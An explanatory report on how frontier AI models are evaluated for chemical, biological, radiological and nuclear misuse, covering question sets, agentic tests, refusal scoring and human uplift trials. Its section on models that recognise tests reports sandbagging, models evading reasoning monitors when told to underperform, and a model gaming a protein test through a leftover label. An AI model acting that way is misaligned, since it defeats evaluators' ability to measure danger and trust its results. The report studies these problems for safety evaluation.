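# Testing AI models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, and how the tests fit with other defences

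## What are CBRN tests of AI models, and what other defences exist?

CBRN tests of AI models assess whether a model could help someone make or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon, and whether the model's safeguards would prevent that. They apply mostly to general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, which can explain scientific papers, write software and work through long tasks with little supervision. The companies that build these models do much of the testing, usually before a release, and outside specialists and government institutes do some.

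Useful and dangerous abilities overlap. A model that can work out why a student's experiment failed can do the same for someone trying to make a weapon. Developers began to act on this in 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each released a model that year with extra protections against weapons-related requests. OpenAI and Anthropic had no definitive evidence that their models could help someone make a weapon, but they added the protections as a precaution because they could no longer rule it out.

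### What an attack needs, and what can stop it

An attack with any of these weapons needs a person or group that intends it, knowledge of how to do it, the practical skill to apply that knowledge, materials and equipment, and an opportunity to act before anyone intervenes. An AI model most directly affects knowledge. It may also affect skill, since a model that can look at the results of a failed procedure and suggest what went wrong supplies a little of what specialists call tacit knowledge, the practical ability that people learn by doing and that written instructions convey poorly. Experts disagree about how much this matters.

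Carter Musheno writes in the Center for Strategic and International Studies guide *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026) that a model can give sophisticated laboratory guidance but cannot yet replace the physical materials and experiments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some experts think equipment, regulated materials and the difficulty of the procedures are still substantial barriers for novices.

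Most defences against these weapons are older than AI, and they target different things an attacker needs. Supply-side controls restrict who can obtain dangerous materials, equipment or laboratory services. They include licences for radioactive sources and the screening of orders by makers of custom DNA. Law enforcement and intelligence services look for people who intend an attack and try to stop them before they have the opportunity. Deterrence targets intent by persuading states and groups that an attack would fail or bring a punishment they could not accept. Other defences limit the damage once an attack has begun. Disease surveillance detects unusual outbreaks early, and medical countermeasures such as vaccines, antivirals and antidotes protect or treat the people exposed.

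AI may change these older defences too. In *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs*, Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini (2026) drew on five expert workshops to set out a research agenda for the US military. They expect AI to improve detection and crisis response, but also to help states and other groups develop more sophisticated weapons. A model's own safeguards add another barrier by limiting access to knowledge. Security planners use the term defence in depth for combining different safeguards so that one can stop what another misses. A worrying test result therefore matters most where the model weakens a barrier that few other defences support.

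### Ability, uplift and safeguards

People who call a model "dangerous" or "safe" often treat three separate questions as one: what the model can do, how much it adds to what a particular person could already do, and whether its safeguards hold against someone determined to get past them. The same model can look dangerous on one question and safe on another, and testers need a different method for each.

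A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do in a dangerous field. Much of this work is automatic. The model answers a set of questions or works through a task, and the testers score the result. Testers also use red teaming, in which experts act as adversaries and explore, sometimes over several days, how much the model could help them. Developers usually supply a safeguards-off version of the model, altered to refuse little or nothing, because a refusal would hide whether the model knew the answer. The alteration is imperfect. When Anthropic tested its Claude Mythos 5.1 model in 2026, the safeguards-off version still sometimes refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks, though the company judged the effect too small to change its conclusions.

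The results of this kind of red teaming depend a good deal on who the experts are. In the same round of tests, Anthropic asked specialists to rate the model's help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights like those of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median score was 2. Two of the chemists thought the model was comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. Anthropic calls this an uplift score, but it is the specialists' opinion of scenarios they had developed with the model, not a measured difference between people who had the model and people who did not.

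An uplift trial estimates how much a model adds to what a person could achieve with other public tools alone. One group gets the model, a second group gets, for example, ordinary internet access, and both attempt the same task. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes one such trial, in which plans scored about two and a half times as high with a Claude model as without. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) divides uplift into help with creating a plan from scratch and help with refining an existing plan. A model might help a lot with one and little with the other, which a single score would hide.

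A highly capable model can still provide little uplift. If someone can already find the right answer with a search engine, a model that answers perfectly adds little except saved time. Uplift also depends on the user's expertise. An explanation that helps a beginner a lot may be of no use to a specialist, who may instead gain from help with a neighbouring field that would be too advanced for the beginner.

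Researchers can seldom run uplift trials in which volunteers work towards an actual weapon. Such a study could break national security law or the treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons, and publishing the results could spread harmful information. Testers therefore often use harmless proxy tasks, such as making a pharmaceutical or growing low-risk bacteria, that require some of the same skills. The less a proxy resembles the dangerous task, the less informative the result is. Trials are also hard to compare. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* points out that studies differ in whom they count as a non-expert, which weapons and stages of an attack they cover, and how they score a plan.

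Ability and uplift alone don't determine what a member of the public can get from the model on sale, which also depends on its safeguards. These include training that leads the model to refuse, limits on who may use it with fewer restrictions, and classifiers, which are separate programs that read requests and answers and block dangerous ones. Testers examine the safeguards by attacking the protected version and looking for failures, which is the other meaning of "red teaming". The shared name causes trouble because this kind of test needs the safeguards on, while a team measuring ability wants them off.

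In 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help attackers who already had ample resources. That judgement covers only one class of attacker and one version of the model. How well the safeguards on a public version work is a separate question. For an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, run and alter, there is much less difference between the versions with and without safeguards. Users can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the files.

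### Why the four domains differ

The four kinds of weapon have little in common beyond the scale of harm they might do. Chemical weapons poison people. Biological weapons use disease-causing organisms or the toxins that living things produce, and some of the organisms can spread from person to person. A radiological weapon scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, whereas a nuclear weapon produces one and requires material that few states can make. The important difference for assessing AI is whether lack of knowledge or lack of material is the greater obstacle to making the weapon.

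Anthropic used to treat all four domains under one heading, but in its February 2026 risk report, which also covers other dangers such as sabotage by AI models, it limited the weapons analysis to chemical and biological weapons. It justifies this by arguing that knowledge can speed up the development of these weapons much more, while access to materials is more of a constraint on radiological and nuclear threats. The argument is about how much AI could add to each threat, not how destructive the weapons are. Anthropic still works with the US Department of Energy on nuclear risks.

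Of the remaining two categories, chemical and biological, Anthropic puts biology first, and within it the threats that could cause a pandemic. A major reason is the potential consequences, which Anthropic also cited when explaining why biological weapons had been a major initial focus of its tests and safeguards. Even if attempts are rare, one success could do enormous damage; the company cites estimates that COVID-19 cost the world economy trillions of dollars. A lack of knowledge and skill is also among the main obstacles to a biological attack, and an AI model could plausibly help attackers overcome it. Chemical attackers would probably need many smaller attacks to cause comparable harm, which would give the authorities chances to detect them.

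Other developers have set similar priorities. In a Tsinghua University thesis, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) surveyed the safety policies of twelve AI developers and found that most of those that described an attacker concentrated on chemical and biological risks. Chemistry has had less attention than biology, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Biology therefore has the most published evidence, and radiological and nuclear weapons have the least, so a general statement about "CBRN risk" may rest on biological tests alone.

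The case for setting nuclear weapons aside is also weaker for some states than for ordinary users. Musheno notes in the CSIS guide that an ordinary user cannot get enriched uranium, specialised facilities or the authority of a state from a chatbot. But Musheno also cites a 2025 paper by David Allison and Stephen Herzog, who argue that AI may lower the knowledge barriers for states that already have scientists, industry or a civil nuclear programme.

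### Who the attacker might be

Possible attackers range from lone novices and small groups with some technical training to experts, insiders at well-equipped laboratories, wealthy organisations and states. Musheno describes this range using ladders and gates. The ladder is the expertise, money, materials, staff and premises an attacker already has, and the gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for that attacker. AI adds some rungs to the ladder. A novice may still be far below the gate, while a laboratory or state that lacked only those rungs may reach it. On this view, the useful measurement is the attacker's remaining distance from the gate. The CSIS guide recommends separate comparisons, with and without the model, for novices, experts, organisations and states.

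The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a continuing debate over whether AI mainly makes existing experts more efficient or lets beginners attempt what they otherwise could not. Records of real misuse are of limited help in settling it. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, with biological misuse as one of seven categories. The US radio station WDBO, reporting on the findings, described misusers ranging from spyware vendors and politically motivated individuals to state-sponsored groups, and mentioned unnamed users who sought help with research that could have led to biological weapons. That range covers every kind of misuse, so it does not show how skilled the people asking about biology were.

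Developers have to decide what kind of attacker to plan for when they set a capability threshold, the level of model ability at which their policy calls for stronger safeguards or restricted release. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one concerns people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, and weapons that already exist. The higher one concerns a well-resourced team that wants to make a new weapon and would otherwise have to recruit one of a handful of world-leading specialists. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes passages in which Microsoft bases its thresholds on the attacker's skill. Microsoft rates the risk as high if a model gives a moderately skilled person meaningful help with a known threat, and as critical if the model significantly lowers the barriers for someone with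 little skill.

Many policies are vaguer than this. Zhang found labels such as "well-resourced" with no explanation of which resources they meant, and the policies of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia did not explicitly describe a CBRN attacker. He proposes that, before they begin, testers state the attacker's technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and available time. These details affect even how testers score an automated test. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, testers could count that as a success or a failure, and the sensible choice depends on whether the assumed attacker could make a hundred attempts and would recognise the one that worked.

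## What do question sets and automated task tests measure?

Question sets are the simplest kind of capability evaluation. They are cheap to run, and testers can put the same questions to every new model and to human specialists. Several developers use the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. It measures practical knowledge of laboratory work with viruses, particularly the ability to work out why an experiment failed. SecureBio chose methods with both legitimate and harmful uses and left out openly hazardous material, so even a perfect score would be evidence of related skills, not of the ability to make a weapon.

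### From questions to a score

Virologists who had PhDs or were working towards them wrote and reviewed the VCT's 322 questions. Each question has a detailed laboratory problem, sometimes with an image, and four to ten statements about it. The model must select every true statement and no false ones, and it gets no credit for a partly right answer. Guessing rarely works, since only one of the 1,024 possible selections from ten statements is right.

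The rule also keeps human scores low, because a specialist who misjudges one statement in ten gets no credit for the whole question. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model in September, reports an average score of 22.1% for 36 virology experts. OpenAI compares its models with a higher score, 31%, which only about one in five experts reached.

Models passed both figures some time ago. In April 2026 a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52%, more than any of the experts. GPT-6 Astra later reached 57.8%. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), published on 2 December, gives a score of about 61% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The model did equally well on a revised VCT that offers fewer shortcuts to the right answer, so it is less likely to have been exploiting flaws in the original questions.

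Anyone comparing VCT scores has to check which questions each model answered. The developers of Beam, another model from 2026, left out 172 questions that require images, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that the result does not describe performance on the whole test. The human scores have a similar weakness, because SecureBio often gives each expert only part of a question set. On another of its tests, the one person who outscored GPT-5.5 had answered only two questions.

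World-Class Biology has 96 questions on knowledge that only a few specialists have. The model writes its own answers, and graders check them against lists of points that an answer must and must not contain. SecureBio has two more sets modelled on the VCT, one on general molecular biology and one on pathogens that a panel of experts considered especially worrying.

Some of the text a model is trained on may resemble the test questions. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, warns that this contamination can make a model look more capable than it is. OpenAI tried to avoid the problem in a question set called TroubleshootingBench. Scientists wrote down laboratory procedures they had used, changed several steps of any that came from a publication, and wrote questions about realistic mistakes.

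OpenAI uses TroubleshootingBench, the VCT questions and two other sets to help judge whether a model could meaningfully help a novice with a known threat. The table shows GPT-6 Astra's results. For three of the sets, OpenAI's mark is roughly the score the best fifth of experts reached. For the tacit-knowledge set, it is the score the experts' most common answers would earn.

| Question set | Questions | OpenAI's mark | GPT-6 Astra, refusals counted as wrong | GPT-6 Astra, refusals counted as right |
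|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (VCT) | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, written answers | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

ProtocolQA covers well-known published procedures, and it is the only set on which the model fell short by either count. If the high scores came mainly from memorised text, we would expect the model to do well on the published procedures and poorly on the private ones. However, different experts set the two marks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

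### What refusals do to a score

A model normally gets no credit for a question it refuses to answer, so training it to be more cautious can lower its score even if it knows as much as before. To correct for this, SecureBio leaves out the refused questions and calculates the percentage of the rest that the model got right, which it calls a refusal-corrected score. OpenAI instead counts every refusal as a right answer, to get a deliberately high estimate.

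How testers count refusals can decide whether a model passes. GPT-6 Astra's results on the 60 tacit-knowledge questions are equivalent to 38 right answers, 6 wrong ones and 16 refusals or evasive replies. The model scores 63% if testers count those 16 as wrong, 86% if they leave them out and 90% if they count them as right. OpenAI's mark is 80%, so the model fails by the first method and passes by the other two. OpenAI attributes most of the apparent jumps in its adjusted scores to safety training, which made the model refuse more often, rather than to greater ability.

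Leaving refusals out can also distort scores, because a model may not refuse at random. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of SecureBio's questions on worrying pathogens and scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the rest. The questions it answered may have been unusually easy, so that result is a poor guide to how the two models compare.

GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 61% is corrected for refusals, so it measures accuracy only on the questions the model answered. It also comes from a version with its biological classifiers switched off, so it doesn't show what an ordinary user would receive. SecureBio tested the public version's protections separately.

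### Tests of longer work with tools

Agentic tests measure whether a model can carry out a long piece of work, which is a different ability from knowing why an experiment failed. Testers give the model a goal and a computer on which it can write and run programs, and often web search or scientific software as well. The model plans its own steps, reads the results and continues until it submits something the testers can score.

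In SecureBio's ReproBAIT, the model receives the papers describing a published biological AI tool and has to rebuild the tool without help. The score is the rebuilt tool's performance as a percentage of the original's. The version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards scored between 77.9% and 106.6% across tasks, so at least one of its tools worked better than the published one. A model with this ability could supply much of the missing skill for a user who understands biology but cannot build such software.

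A model's average score can differ between rounds of testing, so only scores from the same comparison can show whether a newer model is better. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 82% of the original tools' performance. In a later comparison on six tasks, which OpenAI quotes in the GPT-6 Astra card, GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 69% and GPT-6 Astra recovered 83%.

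*ABC-Bench* (2026), which describes another set of agentic tests, recommends tasks that correspond to successive steps on a path to harm, so that testers can estimate a model's chance of completing the whole path. High scores on separate steps can be misleading, because a model that succeeds four times in five at each of five steps completes all five only about a third of the time if its failures are independent. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found that in biological design, models had become good at finding the components they needed but still struggled to complete the design from start to finish. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 reasoned well about biology but sometimes failed because it submitted programs with basic formatting errors.

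OpenAI also needs to test whether a model could help an expert develop a new and highly dangerous threat. It calls this level of ability "Critical", above "High", which concerns novices and known threats. For Critical, it now relies on four tests in which the model predicts the results of laboratory experiments on proteins and viruses. Three are new and use unpublished data, so the model cannot have memorised the answers. GPT-6 Astra scored below OpenAI's threshold on all four. OpenAI admits that the thresholds for the new tests are hard to set, and it based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

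The new tests replace two that turned out to be flawed. In one, the model had to pick the protein designs that would bind to a target, without being told how many there were. Some versions of the model worked out the number from a label that the testers had left in the computer environment. In the other, OpenAI scored DNA designs with a prediction program instead of laboratory results, so a model could do well by reproducing the program's mistakes.

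OpenAI added several exploratory tests for GPT-6.2, and Turner (2026) quotes its descriptions of them in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*. Bio-Probe uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics. The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, and estimates the probability that the experiment will support the hypothesis. A model that did this well could help researchers choose which ideas to test. EUREKA-Bench measures whether a model can invent methods in computational biology, and scores each method separately for accuracy and originality.

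A third test, from Sequitur Research, measures how much of a simulated laboratory project the model can run without guidance once it has begun. The project uses harmless stand-in organisms and would take several weeks in a real laboratory. OpenAI has not yet decided what result would be worrying. The simulation assumes an advanced, well-resourced facility, so the test is more relevant to a state or a large organisation than to someone working alone.

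OpenAI also invited two leading experts in pandemic science to test whether a version of the model without safeguards would suggest new biological threats in response to simple, open-ended requests. They found it weak at this and said it struggled to combine known concepts into anything novel. The exercise imitated an attacker without specialist knowledge who was looking for ideas, so it does not show what an expert with a specific plan could get from the model.

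### Getting a model to do its best

Testers can switch off a model's safeguards to different degrees. They can disable only the classifiers and leave the model's trained refusals in place, or use what SecureBio calls a "railfree" version, which has neither. The difference matters most in agentic tests, where a single refusal can end a long task. In one protein-design test, GPT-5.5 refused so often even with its classifiers off that SecureBio could draw few conclusions from the remaining attempts.

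A safeguards-off version of a model can score lower than the ordinary version. On one of the protein tests for the Critical level, OpenAI's safeguards-off version of GPT-6 Astra scored 0.35 and the ordinary version scored 0.40, against a mark of 0.60. OpenAI reported the higher figure. Testing both versions is sensible because the changes that remove refusals may also affect other behaviour.

Safeguards can make a score too low, but so can the wording of the instructions and limits on the tools and computing a model may use before it answers. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on an open-weight model for programming, describes trying a range of general instructions and reporting the best result. The model did best on the written chemical and biological questions with no general instructions. OpenAI expected GPT-5.5 Pro, which had about ten times as much computing for each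 answer, to beat its specialised biology model GPT-Rosalind-5.5 in some areas.

Better tools can make a large difference to test results. The UK AI Security Institute spent two weeks improving the instructions and tools around one model, without changing the model itself, and raised its success rate on a set of cybersecurity tasks by nearly ten percentage points. The institute's results include no comparable figure for biology, but it acknowledges that its tests in general may underestimate what models can do. OpenAI describes its own results as a lower bound for the same reason.

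Meta did not retrain the model to remove its safety training or strengthen harmful abilities, because it assumed that an attacker would not be an expert in developing language models. But an attacker using an open-weight model would need only one person with that expertise, or a copy that someone else had already altered. Meta says it intends to test retrained versions in future.

Outsiders can judge whether a low score is reassuring only if the developer explains how it ran the test. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with STREAM, a standard for reporting such tests. OpenAI's report on its o3 model at least partly met 11 of the 20 relevant criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met no more than 5 of 19 for any test, and Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 no more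 than 11 of 23. These reports are now old, but readers can check newer ones for the same information, including which version of the model the developer tested, what tools the model had, and which experts it was compared with.

### When every new model passes

A question set is saturated when it can no longer distinguish between strong models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* shows the five leading models scoring within one percentage point of each other on SecureBio's questions about worrying pathogens. A difference that small is weak evidence that one model is more dangerous than another.

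A test can saturate well below 100%. OpenAI thinks TroubleshootingBench may be close to saturation, although GPT-6 Astra's highest estimate on it is 63%. The company is considering retiring both that set and the tacit-knowledge questions. Some questions may be ambiguous or have faulty answers, which limits how high any model can score. A test can also stop being useful for a decision before it saturates. Once each new model scores far above the experts, the developer can't tell from another such score whether the danger has grown since the last release.

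SecureBio describes the latest changes, from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, as mixed. The newer model scored about three points higher on the VCT and slightly higher on the pathogen questions, but lower on molecular biology and on World-Class Biology. Models' progress in biology may have slowed, or their scores may be getting too close to the maximum on these tests to show further progress. These explanations are easier to tell apart with harder tests, such as OpenAI's four for the Critical level, which no model in its GPT-6 Astra comparison has passed.

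### Models that recognise a test

A low score on those harder tests would be misleading if the model had deliberately underperformed, which AI researchers call "sandbagging". A model would have to at least suspect that it was being tested and then act on that suspicion. There is much more evidence that models recognise tests than that they underperform without being prompted to.

Models can underperform when told to. The UK AI Security Institute confirmed this in its own experiments and found that even models several generations old can do it subtly. The institute also tried to detect underperformance by examining what models wrote, including their reasoning, and by looking for signs of deception in their internal activity. Both approaches became less accurate when a larger model underperformed on a complicated task with tools. Detection is difficult partly because a deliberate error can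 look just like an honest one, and models make more honest errors on hard tasks.

In its tests of models up to October 2025, the institute found none that underperformed without being told to. Underperformance would be harder to detect in newer models. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to underperform and avoid detection, the model went undetected. OpenAI's monitors rely heavily on the reasoning a model writes down, and GPT-6 Astra has more control over what it includes there than GPT-5.6 Sol had.

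GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of knowing that it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's system card, notes that the model's scores fell slightly on the biology tests for the High level and worries that it may have underperformed deliberately. He says this worry comes more from a general concern about such behaviour than from the scores. Ordinary variation or changes in training could also explain a small fall.

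Deliberate underperformance would matter more on the Critical-level tests than on the VCT. A model that scores far above every expert on the VCT is plainly not hiding most of its knowledge of virology, and OpenAI already applies its High-level safeguards to it. On the Critical-level tests, however, a low score is part of OpenAI's case for not requiring stronger protections. That case would be more convincing if testers could show that their methods reliably catch a model this capable when it underperforms on instruction. OpenAI's own experiment with GPT-6 Astra suggests that they do not.

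### Chemical, radiological and nuclear tests

Almost everything above concerns biology. OpenAI rates biological and chemical ability as a single category, but it prioritises biological tests, because the potential harm is greater, and applies their results to the whole category. None of the automated tests it lists in that category for GPT-6 Astra is about chemical weapons, and the eight listed under "Biological and Chemical" in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) are all biological. A "High" rating is therefore weak evidence of how much a model could help with a chemical weapon.

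Other developers' tests also focus mainly on biology. Meta concentrated on biological agents, and only one of the tests it lists, a public multiple-choice set called the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, has a chemistry part. Anthropic's chemistry ratings for Claude Mythos 5.1 came from just three specialists. Google DeepMind gives its models one rating for all four domains. *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on testing refusals in biology, reports that Gemini 3 Pro reached the company's early-warning level for CBRN but not the critical one. Readers cannot tell from a combined rating which domain set off the warning.

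The UK AI Security Institute has done more testing in chemistry than most. Its private set of more than 280 open-ended chemistry questions is about as large as its biology set, and experts averaged 48% on the chemistry questions. Models overtook the experts in biology first and by a wider margin, but their chemistry results were catching up quickly by 2025. The chemistry questions cover general knowledge, experiment design and laboratory technique, so they measure overall skill in chemistry and only indirectly the ability to help with a weapon.

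Published radiological and nuclear tests are scarcer still. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists categories for biological and chemical ability, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but none for radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic leaves both out of its weapons analysis because the materials are hard to get. That reason may be right, but it is not based on measurements of the models' knowledge. A system card with no nuclear result does not show whether the model poses a nuclear risk.

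## How much does a model add to what a non-expert can plan?

Question sets measure what a model can do alone. To measure how much it helps a person, researchers run uplift trials, which compare people who have the model with people who have only other resources. If researchers assign people to the groups at random and the groups are large enough, the difference in results estimates how much the model added. In most trials so far, participants have written plans or worked on a computer, not in a laboratory.

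### How an uplift trial works

The choice of participants determines which attackers the result applies to. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* describes a trial that Amazon published in July 2026. In three of its four domains, the trial required volunteers to have taken at least one college-level course in a relevant science but excluded anyone with a degree in it. Amazon reasoned that people with no training could not act on a model's advice, and that people with more training could already plan an attack without it. The second claim is disputable because experts may gain from help outside their own field, and a trial that excludes them cannot detect that.

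The control group has to work without AI, which is harder to arrange now that search engines put AI summaries above their results. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, had their control group use a Google search tab that leaves out the summaries. Anthropic says in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, that it measures uplift against the tools of 2023. That baseline works for measuring how much AI as a whole has helped. To measure how much a new model adds to the ones people already have, researchers would need to let the control group use those older models, and they would normally find a smaller difference.

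Experts usually grade the plans, and they should not know which ones the model helped to write. Amazon's facilitators removed remarks that would reveal this, but the style of an answer can still do so. Zhang and colleagues found that answers written with AI were about 38 words longer on average and more often set out as lists of steps. Participants always know which group they are in, because there is no placebo for a chatbot, and their expectations may affect how well they do.

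Researchers also need to decide before the trial what result would count as worrying. Suppose they score each plan in ten ways and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm on each. If the scores are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant difference even if the model has no effect. Fixing the rule in advance stops researchers from basing their conclusion on whichever measure came out highest.

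### From RAND's study to Anthropic's

RAND, a US research organisation, published an early trial of this kind in 2024. Fifteen small teams each planned a biological attack and were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, the two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64). If the models had made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 64% of the time.

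With fifteen teams, RAND's study could detect only a very large effect. The teams used models from the summer of 2023 with safeguards on, so refusals hindered them. The result is therefore evidence about the models of that time, but little evidence about current ones. In 2024, OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 experts and 50 students and found at most a mild uplift, which was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

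Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) presents the company's later trials as an important update to the earlier evidence. In the best known trial, published in May 2025, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources. The other groups also had Claude Opus 4 or Claude Sonnet 4 with safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of the steps involved.

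The control group scored 25% on average, users of Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and users of Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic expressed these results as multiples of the control score, 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. It had concluded from its threat analysis that a multiple of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Both models were below 2.8, but Anthropic judged Opus 4 too close to that threshold to rule out a serious risk and released it with stronger protections. Sonnet 4 kept the lighter protections, and in February 2026 it was still the most capable model Anthropic offered with only those.

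Every participant made critical errors, including those with Opus 4. Plans earn credit for each correct step, so a plan can score reasonably well and still contain a mistake that would make it fail. An attacker with months instead of two days might find and correct the mistake, but might still lack the materials or practical skill to carry out the plan. Anthropic lists persistence, materials and tacit knowledge among the things that a written trial leaves out.

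Few other developers had anything comparable at the time. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven AI companies, credited only Anthropic with a human uplift trial, although OpenAI had run the GPT-4 trial in 2024.

### The arithmetic of a relative threshold

Anthropic reports scores of 63% ± 13% for the Opus 4 group and 25% ± 13% for the control group, but does not say what the ± 13% means. It could be a standard deviation, which describes how much individual participants' scores varied, or a margin of error for each group's average.

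The multiple is the score with the model divided by the control score. If we treat the control score as exactly 25%, the Opus 4 group's range of 50% to 76% gives multiples of 2.0 to 3.0. The threshold of 2.8 lies inside that range.

The control score is uncertain too, and because we divide by it, an error in it has a large effect on the multiple. With the Opus 4 score held at 63%, a control score of 38% would give a multiple of 1.7, and a control score of 12% would give 5.3. A rough 95% range that allows for uncertainty in both scores is about 1.7 to 3.7 if the margins are standard deviations and each group had nine people, or about 1.4 to 4.4 if they are 95% margins of error. The ranges for the two groups do not overlap, so the trial is good evidence that Opus 4 improved the plans, but it is very weak evidence about whether the true multiple was above or below 2.8.

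A multiple also has a ceiling, because no plan can score more than 100%. The highest possible multiple is 100 divided by the control score:

| Control group's score | Highest possible multiple | Could a perfect result exceed 2.8? |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.0 | Yes |
| 25% | 4.0 | Yes |
| 36% | 2.8 | No |
| 40% | 2.5 | No |

The control group scored 25%, so no model could have reached Anthropic's upper threshold of 5. If the control group had scored 40%, even a model that led every participant to a perfect plan would have reached only 2.5, and the rule would have classed the risk as acceptable. Anthropic gives an alternative for the upper threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, but does not define it. If it means a gain of 80 percentage points, it also requires a control score of 20% or less.

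Control scores can rise for reasons unrelated to the model, such as better search engines, an easier task or more generous grading. When Deloitte updated its grading scheme, it also applied the new scheme to an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, with a result of 1.53. Without that step, nobody could have told whether a difference between the older and newer models came from the models or the grading.

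A very low control score has the opposite effect and makes small gains look large. An increase from 5% to 14% is a 2.8-fold improvement, even though most of the plan is still wrong. Measuring the gain in percentage points avoids both distortions, but it treats an increase from 5% to 15% as equal to one from 85% to 95%, and the latter may be what makes a plan workable. The safest practice is to publish both scores and the number of critical errors, and to base the decision on more than one of them.

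### Amazon's trial in all four domains

Amazon's study is far larger than Anthropic's and covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons separately. Amazon invited more than 7,000 people, over 2,000 registered, and 527 took part. They used either an unnamed model that Amazon had not yet released or an ordinary search engine.

Each domain had three groups, most with about 45 people. The control-only group planned without the model, and the treatment-only group had it from the start. The crossover group planned without the model on the first day, then revised the same plans with its help on a second day. Amazon estimated the uplift in writing a plan by comparing the treatment-only group with everyone who had started without the model, and the uplift in revising one by comparing the crossover group's second versions with their first.

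Nobody revised a plan without the model, so any improvement in the revised plans could have come partly from the extra four hours on the second day.

Two technical experts and two specialists in terrorism or security graded each plan, and Amazon brought in others when the scores were far apart. The paper lists 46 technical and 32 operational experts in describing its method, or 78 in all, but gives a total of 67 in its conclusion. Double counting probably explains the difference, because the 46 include 11 radiological and 11 nuclear experts who the paper says were largely the same people. Counting them once gives 67. The group sizes also add up to 531 instead of 527, which the paper does not explain.

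Amazon called uplift "material" only if a measure passed two tests. The difference had to be statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons, and it had to be at least 10% of the measure's range, which is one point on a scale from 0 to 10. The second test excludes differences that are real but too small to matter, which a large study can detect. Under the stated rule, a measure had to pass both tests for writing a plan and again for revising one.

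Only the radiological domain met the criterion, with a result the paper describes as slightly above the threshold. However, the paper reports significant gains only in the technical quality of plans that people wrote with the model from the start, and no matching gain in revised plans. Either the paper omits that gain or Amazon applied the rule less strictly than it was written. In chemistry, the model helped people improve the non-scientific parts of existing plans by an amount close to the threshold, but it did not improve the science. Biology gave the least cause for concern. In at least one domain, the model had significant effects on both writing and revising, but in opposite directions.

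The trial found no material uplift in three domains, but it could have missed a moderate effect. Only about 45 people started with the model in each domain, and the correction for multiple comparisons makes real effects harder to detect as well as making false alarms rarer.

Amazon's other measures show that a capable model doesn't always provide much uplift. Experts rated the model's instruction as equal to or better than an expert's in 69% of chemical cases, 68% of radiological ones, 26% of nuclear ones and 19% of biological ones, all above Amazon's 10% threshold. Yet the model provided no material uplift in chemistry, where its rating was highest, probably because people could find much of the same information by searching.

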